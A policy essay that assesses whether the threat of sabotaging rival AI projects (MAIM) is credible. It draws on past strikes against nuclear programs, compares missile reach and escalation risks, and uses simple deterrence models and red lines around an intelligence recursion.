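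Braut-Hegghammer suggests that early strikes might work better because a state that has barely started a weapons program may decide that rebuilding costs too much. Once a state has mastered the technology, it can rebuild faster, has already invested a great deal, and has influential people who want the work to continue. Attacking it at that stage may even speed up its pursuit of a weapon.

### Syria in 2007 and Iran since 2025

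In September 2007, Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about it, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that very difficult anyway. The strike is probably the clearest success for bombing. But Israel's earlier raid on Osirak, and its declaration afterward that it would not let hostile neighbors acquire nuclear weapons, had not deterred Syria from building the reactor.

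Iran was a much harder target, with several large sites, its own experts and a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to bomb grade. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its main facilities, including Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program, but in an early assessment the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by a few months (Fortune, 2025). Unnamed officials said the centrifuges were largely intact and the uranium had survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*.

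American intelligence agencies later settled on a longer delay. Before the strikes, they thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they raised that estimate to about nine months to a year, according to ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Measured from the middle of each range, the bombing added about six months, which is the minimum delay that Delaney thinks a Chinese attack on American AI would have to cause.

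The war that began in February 2026 has apparently done little more to delay Iran's nuclear program. After two months of fighting, the American estimate of Iran's nuclear timeline had not changed (The News, 2026). The attacks focused on Iran's conventional forces, although Israel did hit some nuclear targets (Slattery, Landay and Banco, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, 2026). To set Iran back much further, the attackers would have to destroy or remove its enriched uranium, according to Israel Hayom (*US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites*, 2026). In August, experts still thought that Iran might have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing (ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026).

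These estimates measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* warns against confusing that with the time needed to rebuild the whole program. The bombing set back the whole program far more. In late October 2026, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the bombed sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Iran's nuclear industry may therefore need years to recover, even though Iran could build a single bomb within about a year of deciding to.

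The strikes also made the program harder to see. By June 2026, Iran had still not told the IAEA what had happened to the bombed sites or the material stored there (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*). In September, the agency said it had been unable to verify the program for over a year (The Jerusalem Post, *Watchdog unable to verify Iran's nuclear program for over a year*). Grossi was still asking about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The American estimate is therefore partly a guess, because no inspector has seen this material since the first attack.

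### Plans to attack China's program

None of these targets was a great power. The closest any state came to attacking a great power's nuclear program was in the 1960s, when the United States and then the Soviet Union considered bombing China's. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the American debate as a precedent for MAIM.

President Kennedy feared that a Communist China with nuclear weapons would behave more aggressively, and he seriously considered using force to prevent it. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using tactical nuclear weapons against the Chinese facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. The United States approached the Soviet Union about acting together, but no joint action followed. By September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers preferred letting China test a bomb to launching an unprovoked attack. China held its first test the following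 month.

Fuhrmann attributes the American decision partly to concern about the military consequences. The United States also had a huge nuclear arsenal that could deter China if waiting proved to be a mistake. Supporters of MAIM would say that a state facing a rival's superintelligence might have no such fallback, since a strategic monopoly could neutralize its nuclear weapons. If they are right, American restraint in 1964 is weak evidence about what a government would do over AI. But leaders would have to be convinced of that danger before they stopped waiting and attacked, and leaders in 1964 knew far more about what an atomic bomb could do than anyone now knows about superintelligence.

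The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969, more than four years after the first Chinese test. Soviet officials sounded out the United States about how it would react and got no encouragement. In September, the Soviet and Chinese premiers met in Beijing and agreed to resume border talks.

The Soviet Union's reasons for not attacking are not well documented. American disapproval, China's small nuclear arsenal and the prospect of a long war with the world's most populous country could all have contributed, and the talks made a strike less urgent. Some historians believe the Soviet threats pushed China to negotiate, but the negotiations were about the border, and China kept its nuclear weapons.

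### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

The raids on Iraq and Syria, to the extent they succeeded, each hit a single building that the owner could not replace without outside help. American AI developers use many sites and buy most of their equipment from commercial suppliers. A foreign government could block their rebuilding, as France did Iraq's, only by cutting off the chips made in Taiwan. In this respect the United States looks much more like Iran in 2025 than Iraq in 1981. China is somewhere in between, since it would have more trouble replacing lost chips.

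Timing is also a problem for MAIM. Strikes on nuclear programs seem to work best early, but MAIM's main red line, the intelligence recursion, comes late, when the rival already has the chips, the researchers and a nearly complete method. Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning suggests that such a state would rebuild quickly and with more determination. A strike years earlier would hit a less capable program, but the attacker would be bombing an ordinary commercial data center because of what a later one might be used for.

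On the other hand, an AI project depends on its facilities for longer than a nuclear weapons program does. Once Iran had enriched its uranium to 60 percent, it had done most of the work needed to reach bomb grade, and it could store the uranium. A developer can store model weights even more easily, but turning an unfinished model into superintelligence would still take enormous computing power, possibly for months. Destroying a large share of a country's chips could therefore set back an AI project more than attacking centrifuges would set back a state that already has enough enriched uranium.

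A small weapons program can grow many times over if a dictator angered by a strike decides to fund it, as Iraq's did after the Osirak raid. Spending on AI would be hard to increase by as much, because American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. But a government could still take over a commercial project, give it priority for power and chips, and place it under military secrecy. That would resemble Iraq's response, in which the raid turned a disorganized effort into a national goal.

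An AI project's buildings would be harder to hide than Iraq's enrichment plants were. Iraq scattered its enrichment work across multiple plants and learned from the KGB how to mask heat, but those masking techniques would be of little use at a site that gives off a gigawatt. A state that lost its largest data centers could not train a leading model in a few disguised factories. It could, however, hide the project by dividing the work among many ordinary-looking commercial data centers.

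Bombing data centers would probably disrupt inspections too. Before June 1981, French technicians and IAEA inspectors could watch Iraq's most important nuclear site, and before June 2025 inspectors could measure Iran's uranium. In both countries, the attackers knew less about the program after the strikes. This is a serious problem for MAIM, whose supporters want the threat of attack to make rivals accept inspections. The threat might work until someone carries it out, but a state that has just been bombed has good reason to suspect inspectors of gathering information for the next attack.

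Nearly all the evidence comes from attacks on states without nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not generally stop states from attacking nuclear programs, and that states would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. This finding offers limited support for MAIM because the published version of the study (2010) covers only nonnuclear targets, whose retaliation an attacker could expect to survive. Iraq did fire Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant in 1991, when Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons, but the two countries had been enemies for decades, Iraq was already under heavy bombardment, and the missiles came nowhere near the plant.

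## Would a state carry out the threat against a nuclear-armed rival?

MAIM mainly concerns the United States, China and Russia. Unlike Iraq or Syria, each of these countries could respond to an attack by destroying the attacker's cities. The threat to bomb a rival's data centers is therefore credible only if the attacker has conventional (non-nuclear) weapons that can reach them and is willing to risk nuclear war by using those weapons.

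### What each side can reach

The United States can strike at the longest range. In June 2025, B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran, bombed its nuclear sites and flew home. American ships and submarines carry conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly about 1,600 kilometers. According to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the Chinese government has expressed concern about American mid-range missiles in the Philippines.

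China has much better air defenses than Iran, though, and some of its data centers are far inland, such as Huawei's site at Horinger, about 500 kilometers from the coast. An American attack on such a site might have to start with strikes on Chinese radars and air defenses, which would look to Beijing like the start of a much larger war. The United States is also poorly prepared for that war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) concludes that the American arsenal is so depleted that it can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A raid on a few data centers would not need many weapons, but any wider conflict that followed might require a large supply.

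China built most of its conventional missiles to hit targets in its own region. The Pentagon estimates that Chinese strikes can reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometers), far enough to threaten American forces in the western Pacific. The main exception is the new DF-27 missile. Erickson (2025), in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, calls China the first country publicly assessed to have fielded a conventional intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The Pentagon estimates the DF-27's range at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. At the upper end of that range, it could reach Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States.

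China's conventional ballistic missiles probably can't reach the largest AI data centers yet. From China's northeastern corner, a range of 8,000 kilometers covers roughly the northern three-quarters of the Pacific coast, including Seattle and San Francisco. New Carlisle, Memphis and Abilene are all more than 9,000 kilometers from the nearest Chinese territory. The Pentagon's range estimate may be too low, and China could build a version with a longer range. According to Erickson, a Chinese textbook for senior officers predicted in 2020 that major powers would come to rely on conventional missiles capable of fast, precise strikes anywhere in the world.

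Russia can do more than China. Its bombers carry the Kh-101, a conventional cruise missile with a range of thousands of kilometers that Russia has fired at Ukraine for years, and the United States has no defense against advanced cruise missiles. Russia may also have a stronger motive. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of sabotaging their rivals' projects or stealing their models. Delaney similarly argues that China can still hope to compete in AI, while Russia can't. Russia may be more likely than China to use missiles, although most discussions of MAIM assume that China would be the one to attack the United States.

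The number of targets also limits what a state could do. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that the threat behind MAIM therefore isn't credible. An attacker would need to hit far fewer sites to cripple one developer, because a developer may keep most of its chips at two or three. But destroying half of America's AI compute would mean hitting dozens of sites, and Mazarr is probably right that China couldn't do that with conventional weapons.

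### Could the victim mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one?

Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, and radar can then track the missile, but neither can reveal what kind of warhead it carries. An ICBM fired from China would reach the United States in about half an hour. In that time the president would have to decide whether the country was under nuclear attack.

Delaney raises this problem for two older Chinese ICBMs, the DF-41 and the DF-5B. China seemingly couldn't fire either at a data center and let the United States know that the warhead wasn't nuclear. Chinese leaders would understand the danger and might be especially reluctant to use missiles at all because of it.

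The DF-27 only partly solves the problem. American officers now know that a long-range Chinese missile might be conventional, which gives them a reason to hesitate. But the Pentagon's 2024 report listed a nuclear warhead among the DF-27's possible payloads, and Erickson warns that missile families with both nuclear and conventional versions could increase the risk of misinterpretation in a crisis. The DF-21 and DF-26 pose the same problem, as does Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile, which has a nuclear version, the Kh-102. American B-2s can also carry nuclear bombs.

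China could announce that its missiles were conventional, but the United States would have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. The two countries are also badly prepared to communicate in such a crisis. Erickson notes that China has refused sustained talks on reducing the risks from ballistic missiles. The Pentagon reports that the Chinese military turned down a call with the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in late 2024. The Pentagon says it intends to open more channels between the two militaries.

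The ambiguity may matter less in a small attack. A handful of missiles heading for data centers could not destroy America's nuclear forces, which are spread across bomber bases, submarines at sea and hundreds of silos. The president could wait for the missiles to land and still retaliate. China can be less confident that its forces would survive an attack. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 600 warheads, with more in production, while the United States has several thousand. If American bombers crossed into China to attack a data center, Chinese commanders might fear that their nuclear forces were next.

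### The danger of escalation

Even if the victim knows the warheads are conventional, it may retaliate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility, because a rival could deter maiming attacks by threatening to retaliate. They point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data center would probably be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

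Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat, but to show that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. They point out that no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly what would bring a nuclear response. But the example also weakens their case that a rival would dare to attack, because if a vague threat of retaliation has protected the grid, it may also protect the data centers that depend on the grid.

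AI data centers are also closely tied to the rest of the economy and to the armed forces, so Delaney expects that the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. For example, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, a company that trains AI models, also stopped taxis and payments across Russia. An attacker might mean to disable one training run but end up shutting down banks, hospitals and military logistics. The victim's government would respond to the damage it could see, and it could not know whether more attacks were coming.

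Retaliation is easier to threaten against a kinetic strike than against most other maiming attacks. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND discusses how a state might avert attacks on its AI projects. The victim would know who had launched a large kinetic strike, but it might never learn who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination. A government that feared retaliation would therefore have good reason to prefer covert attacks.

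Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major war directly against each other. They have fought smaller ones. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other's air bases and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. So a conventional strike on a nuclear power's homeland is possible and need not lead to nuclear war. But India and Pakistan had been through many crises together, and neither was trying to take away something the other considered decisive for its future. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, both held back from bombing China's nuclear program in the 1960s, when China had few nuclear weapons or none.

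Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. If it did, he thinks the chance that it would use maiming attacks to delay American AI by at least six months is about 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 42 percent. That figure covers every kind of attack, including cyberattacks, and Delaney thinks the more severe kinds are much less likely. The chance of a missile strike must therefore be well below 42 percent, though he gives no separate figure.

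### Would fear for survival outweigh the risk?

Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the objection that strikes could escalate by saying that doing nothing could be even more dangerous. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it might accept a serious risk of nuclear war to prevent that. In TIME, they argue that if China were about to develop a self-improving superintelligence, the United States might rationally threaten sabotage, and that it should expect Chinese and Russian leaders to reason the same way.

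Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, although they are arguing against a race to superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states care most about survival, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers. They point out that these same assumptions might lead the United States to race. An American government that justified racing on these grounds would be inconsistent if it then assumed that China would not respond.

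Nobody could hold the stronger state to a promise not to abuse its power, which political scientists call a commitment problem. The weaker state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

This argument depends on the weaker state losing its nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts this would happen. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all its weapons at once, using a plan the attacker could never test in realistic conditions. The defender could respond with decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. Fearon thinks that even a country with an enormous advantage in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, China and Russia would have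 much less reason to risk a nuclear war over a superintelligence the Americans could control.

A country that could dominate its rivals also might not want to. Delaney distinguishes between being able to defeat any adversary and being able to do so with negligible losses. An American government that could defeat China might still prefer trade and rapid growth at home to a confrontation, especially if a few Chinese warheads could reach American cities. But he doubts that Chinese leaders would rely on American restraint.

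Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Mueller argues that the fear of a disarming strike could cause an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor and a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons.

An attack motivated by this fear would make the most sense when the attacker believes that its nuclear weapons can still keep the victim's retaliation limited but soon won't be able to. If it strikes much earlier, it risks war over a danger that may never appear, and if it waits too long, it can no longer deter retaliation. Leaders would have to recognize the right moment from uncertain intelligence about a rival's secret project.

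### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of how likely the race to AGI is to lead to preventive attacks. It treats this as a political question and takes rapid technical progress as given. RAND later published a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes much of the argument in his newsletter about AI research (*Import AI 430*, 2025).

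Burdette and Demelash identify four variables that affect whether a state attacks:

- how the state expects the balance of power to change
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- how much each would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway

An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to get it will gain a lasting lead. An intelligence recursion would also raise the odds. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that has fallen behind may think it has time to catch up.

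How well a strike would work depends heavily on how the targeted project is built. Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that AGI doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Dispersal makes an attack less likely to work and so less tempting. MAIM's supporters want data centers to stay vulnerable, because they expect mutual vulnerability to discourage the race that would give states a reason to attack.

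Attacking a nuclear power could have enormous consequences. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might risk an attack if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and thought force could prevent this without a general war. Such a war could bring about the destruction they were trying to avoid. Israel could be fairly confident of avoiding one when it struck Iraq in 1981, but a state attacking the United States or China could not be nearly as confident.

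The fourth variable is how likely the rival is to start a war or make extreme demands once it is stronger. A state that expects this has less to lose by fighting now. The evidence on whether China expects this from the United States is mixed. The Pentagon reports that Beijing believes both American parties are committed to containing China's rise, which might make conflict seem inevitable to Beijing. But Beijing kept seeking contact with Washington in 2024, and the Pentagon claims that relations are better than they have been in many years.

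A rough inequality shows how these variables interact, although it is not part of Burdette and Demelash's framework. Suppose that without an attack there is a chance p that the rival's project will lead to the attacker's subjugation, and that the attack would remove a fraction r of that chance. Let S be the harm from subjugation and N the harm from nuclear war. If attacking raises the chance of nuclear war from q₀ to q, then a government that ignores all other costs would attack when

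p · r · S > (q − q₀) · N

Leaders who consider subjugation and nuclear war equally bad, and who put p at 50 percent, would accept up to 25 percentage points of additional nuclear risk for an attack that would remove half the danger, but no more than 5 points for one that would remove a tenth. Leaders who considered nuclear war twice as bad as subjugation would accept half as much additional risk in each case. Those who already expected a war would see less additional risk in attacking, because q₀ would be higher.

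Destroying the five largest sites would delay American AI by only about two months, which would remove little of the danger unless the attacker could catch up in that time. Fearon's argument also lowers p, since a state that keeps a working nuclear deterrent is hard to subjugate. If p were 10 percent and an attack removed half the danger, leaders would accept only 5 percentage points of additional risk. To justify an attack, they would have to believe that the rival's AI would be overwhelming, that the strike would be effective and that the risk of escalation was fairly low.

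Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI, by striking a rival that is about to get it, than to prevent a monopoly. This fits poorly with MAIM, which predicts that the countries that are behind will attack the leader.

One plausible reason for this difference is that a country that already has AGI knows what it is worth, while a country without it has to guess. Another is that the leading country may expect its AI to help it attack effectively and protect itself from retaliation. Such an attack would extend that country's dominance, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

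Supporters of MAIM could accept most of the framework and still expect more attacks. They assume that leaders will come to see superintelligence as an imminent threat to their survival, and Burdette and Demelash agree that an attack is most likely then. Clark concludes that explaining the power of advanced AI to political leaders, though it seems obviously right, may also make them more willing to start a war over it.

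Games and formal models give some support to the more pessimistic view. In a role-playing game about the AI race, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers also said that this concern had grown over time. In Root's game-theoretic model of the race between the United States and China (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026), mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and preemptive strikes make the situation less stable. But players in a game don't face real retaliation, and a model's results depend on how its designer values each outcome. Both are more useful for showing that leaders could have a reason to attack than for estimating how often they would.

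### Would leaders see the danger in time?

A government has to recognize the danger before it can attack to prevent it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that leaders would have to be highly confident that a rival's AI was about to give it a decisive advantage, and that this will be hard to judge, especially for a country whose own AI isn't far behind. They think it possible that the United States could gain such an advantage because China failed to understand what was happening. Governments also treat training AI as normal and legitimate, while they consider firing missiles at data centers unthinkable.

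David Abecassis of MIRI raised similar doubts about governments' foresight, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. He also argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that the United States and China will probably both fail to monitor each other's most advanced AI work.

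Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centers. Both already do such work when little is at stake. Many American national security analysts understand the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja think we should assume their Chinese counterparts do too. They also point out that in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence.

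The claim that states would prepare attacks is convincing. According to the Pentagon, Chinese hackers got into critical American infrastructure in 2024, in campaigns such as Volt Typhoon, and showed that they could disrupt the American military in a conflict. Beijing didn't need to be persuaded that superintelligence was near to do this. But preparing an attack is much easier than deciding to carry it out. Spies and hackers can work in secret under general orders, while the attacking country's top leaders would have to approve a missile strike on a nuclear power, and they may not share their analysts' views.

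The assumption about Chinese analysts is weaker. Delaney thinks a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that the current approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking agree that experts there saw the competition as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound disadvantage, but he adds that this could change if either country faced a sudden threshold. AI has advanced a lot since then, so Chinese views may already have shifted. Delaney still thinks China has a good chance of understanding the danger, because he expects it to spy effectively on American developers and to become more aware as AI improves. He thinks the effects of a new technology are much harder to predict than its development.

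Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that norms will adapt to strategic realities. Few people in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously, yet it later became the basis of relations between the superpowers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as officials come to understand superintelligence, they will see attempts to build it as threatening and accept sabotage as self-defense.

Norms did change after 1930, but people had seen what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the superpowers then had years to adjust. People might see no comparable demonstration of a superintelligence's power until it was too late to stop it. If a recursion took months, governments would have to abandon a long-standing taboo against attacking nuclear powers in less time than they usually take to negotiate a treaty. They might do so after a severe AI accident or an unmistakable military breakthrough.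 Without such an event, cautious leaders could keep asking for better intelligence until the chance to attack had passed.

A war over something other than AI could remove much of this hesitation. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Leaders would not need to believe in superintelligence to order such attacks, just as the leaders of Iran and Ukraine did not in 2026. But a threat that China would carry out only during a war over Taiwan would do little to deter an American AI project in peacetime.

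## Would the threat make the rival stop?

A government can believe a threat to bomb its data centers and still continue its AI program. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that this may well happen under MAIM. A state would lose about as much by halting its program as by having a rival destroy it. It may as well continue, because the attack may never come and may not work if it does.

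Most deterrent threats don't have this weakness, because carrying them out leaves the offender worse off than if he had done nothing. A burglar who gets caught goes to prison. If the only penalty were returning what he stole, burglary would be worth trying whenever there was some chance of getting away with it.

### A model of the rival's choice

Suppose that finishing the project is worth G more to a state than halting it, and that a successful strike leaves the state worse off than halting by c. Let p be the chance that a strike comes and succeeds. A state that races gains G with probability 1 − p and loses c with probability p, so on average racing pays if

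(1 − p)G − pc > 0, which is the same as p < G/(G + c)

| What a strike would cost beyond the loss of the project | G | c | Racing pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Some further damage | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| A serious risk of war | 100 | 400 | 20% |

The top row shows the RAND researchers' objection in its simplest form. If a strike would leave the rival no worse off than halting would, the rival gains by racing unless the strike is certain to come and succeed.

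In practice c is more than zero. A state that halts keeps its data centers and can use them for ordinary AI services, while a state that is bombed has to rebuild them, which would cost roughly $195 billion for the five largest American sites. People may also die in the attack. Above all, the strike could lead to a wider war. If a government considers nuclear war a hundred times as bad as giving up G, it needs to see only a 4 percent chance of nuclear war for c to reach 400.

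But the attacker runs the same 4 percent risk, and fear of escalation is the main reason it might not strike. Whatever raises c therefore tends to lower p. Leaders would find it easier to order a raid that both sides expect to stay limited, but that threat would make the rival stop only if it thought the raid at least 83 percent likely to come and succeed. The threshold falls to 20 percent for a raid that might start a nuclear war, but the rival may doubt that anyone would order one.

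Whether the threat is strong enough depends on how much the attacker fears the rival's project. Leaders who consider subjugation as bad as nuclear war, and see a 50 percent chance that the project will lead to it, would accept a 4-point increase in the risk of nuclear war for an attack that removed at least 8 percent of the danger of subjugation. If they put the chance of subjugation at 10 percent, the attack would have to remove at least 40 percent of the danger. Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but their conclusion covers the race as a whole. A strike would presumably be more likely against a state that had openly begun an intelligence recursion.

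The model also assumes that a successful strike ends the project, but destroying even several large data centers may only delay it. If the state still ends up with half of G after the attack and the penalty c is 20, it gains 30 even when the strike succeeds, so the threat can't deter it at any probability. The threat could deter it only if c exceeded 50. David Abecassis similarly argues in an essay for MIRI that a mere delay on the way to world domination seems too weak a threat. To deter a determined state, the attacker would probably have to threaten things unrelated to AI, or general hostilities, which is far more dangerous.

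Abecassis also says the threat might work better than the averages suggest, because governments are often risk-averse. A high chance of losing an enormous investment could deter them even if the gamble looked favorable on average. But fear of a rival's superintelligence might make them accept risks they would normally refuse.

### Slowing a rival instead of stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND researchers' objection and answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Even a state determined to build it might go more slowly or choose safer methods. To encourage this, Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state that complied would give up those methods and keep the rest of its AI program.

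A state is easier to deter if it can still develop AI more slowly. Suppose that a successful recursion is worth 100 to the state, slower development led by humans is worth 70, and being bombed is worth −20. Compared with the slower route, the state gains 30 if the recursion succeeds and loses 90 if it is bombed. Racing is therefore the better choice only if the probability of a strike is below 30/(30 + 90), or 25 percent. If the state's only alternative were to abandon AI, the probability would have to reach 83 percent to deter it.

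This answer to the objection is good if the attacker would leave the slower project alone. The attacker may find that hard to promise, because slower development could also eventually lead to superintelligence. The attacker would gain time and perhaps safety, but the balance of power might still shift against it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat to slow a rival by making it spend money and effort on hardening. In the model, lowering p by 10 percentage points is worth a tenth of G + c to the racing state. That is 12 if c is 20, but 50 if c is 400, which is half of what the state hoped to gain. A severe threat could therefore lead a rival to spend heavily on bunkers and air defenses, which would make its project harder to stop. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile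 strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected such a response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also considers it possible that the threat of sabotage alone would lead countries to police themselves. However, in role-playing exercises Abecassis has seen about the AI race, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept going at a reduced pace. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

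### What if the other side keeps going?

A state's gain from racing, G, depends partly on what its rival does. If the United States expects China to build superintelligence as soon as American developers stop, then halting means being dominated, and G is much larger. Tripling G to 300, with c still at 400, raises the threshold from 20 to 43 percent.

An attacker that wants its rival to stop has to stop as well. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack American data centers, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI development. He expects that the United States would escalate if China attacked while still racing ahead. An agreement between them would have to be verifiable, or each side would be tempted to break it first.

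*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race, suggests that the danger of losing control of a superintelligence would not by itself make both sides stop. In the model, a player that waits does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so even a far worse catastrophe does not make the players more reluctant to go ahead. Root, however, finds that adding shared risks such as misaligned AI to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. A government that fears losing control has a reason to want everyone to stop, but has a reason to stop first only if it thinks others will follow.

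The stronger state could also try to avoid an attack without halting, by convincing its rivals that it would not use superintelligence against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and identifies two obstacles. A penalty for breaking the promise that seems large today may seem trivial to a country that has since become vastly richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could make the promise now and break it later. And even if today's leaders are sincere, they may be replaced, or change their minds once domination is within reach.

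Patell and Guest think the task is easier if the rival is unsure whether superintelligence would bring such power. The United States might then only need to lower the rival's fear enough to make an attack seem unnecessary. In the model, a racing state that does this lowers p without giving up any of G, so it may prefer this to halting. But this would weaken MAIM, because the threat of attack would no longer slow the race.

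### Where is the red line?

A threat can change a rival's behavior only if the rival knows what to avoid and the attacker notices if the rival does it anyway. MAIM's main red line is the intelligence recursion, which does not include research in which AI only assists human researchers.

Developers could automate AI research gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the work and people a little less, so that no single step looks like grounds for a strike. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Delaney adds that the United States could also enlarge its training runs and its stock of chips slowly enough to give China no obvious moment to intervene. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding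 agents. A state waiting for research to become fully autonomous would have to decide how little human involvement it would treat as full autonomy.

The opposite danger is that the recursion is over in days or weeks, which Abecassis thinks is possible. He points out that a state that waits for it to begin is reacting as late as possible. A short recursion would also make the escalation ladder hard to use. A government that started with a cyberattack, checked whether it had worked, and gave the rival time to reconsider might have no time left to launch missiles. If it expected this, it might skip the cyberattack.

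Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which they think leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. If a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, they add, states could agree on earlier red lines and enforce them through inspections.

Moving the line earlier is also difficult, according to Abecassis. AI models improve in broad ways, so a developer that trains a model to be better at programming probably makes it better at AI research too, even if it didn't intend to. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can make it considerably more capable after training by giving it better tools. Even the developer would therefore find it hard to respect a red line based on what a model can do. Abecassis suggests drawing the line around the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which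 outsiders can observe much more easily. But this would also hold back a lot of useful AI, so the rival would have more to lose by complying.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. Laws often rely on vague words like "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never fire. A state unsure where the line is might stop well short of it.

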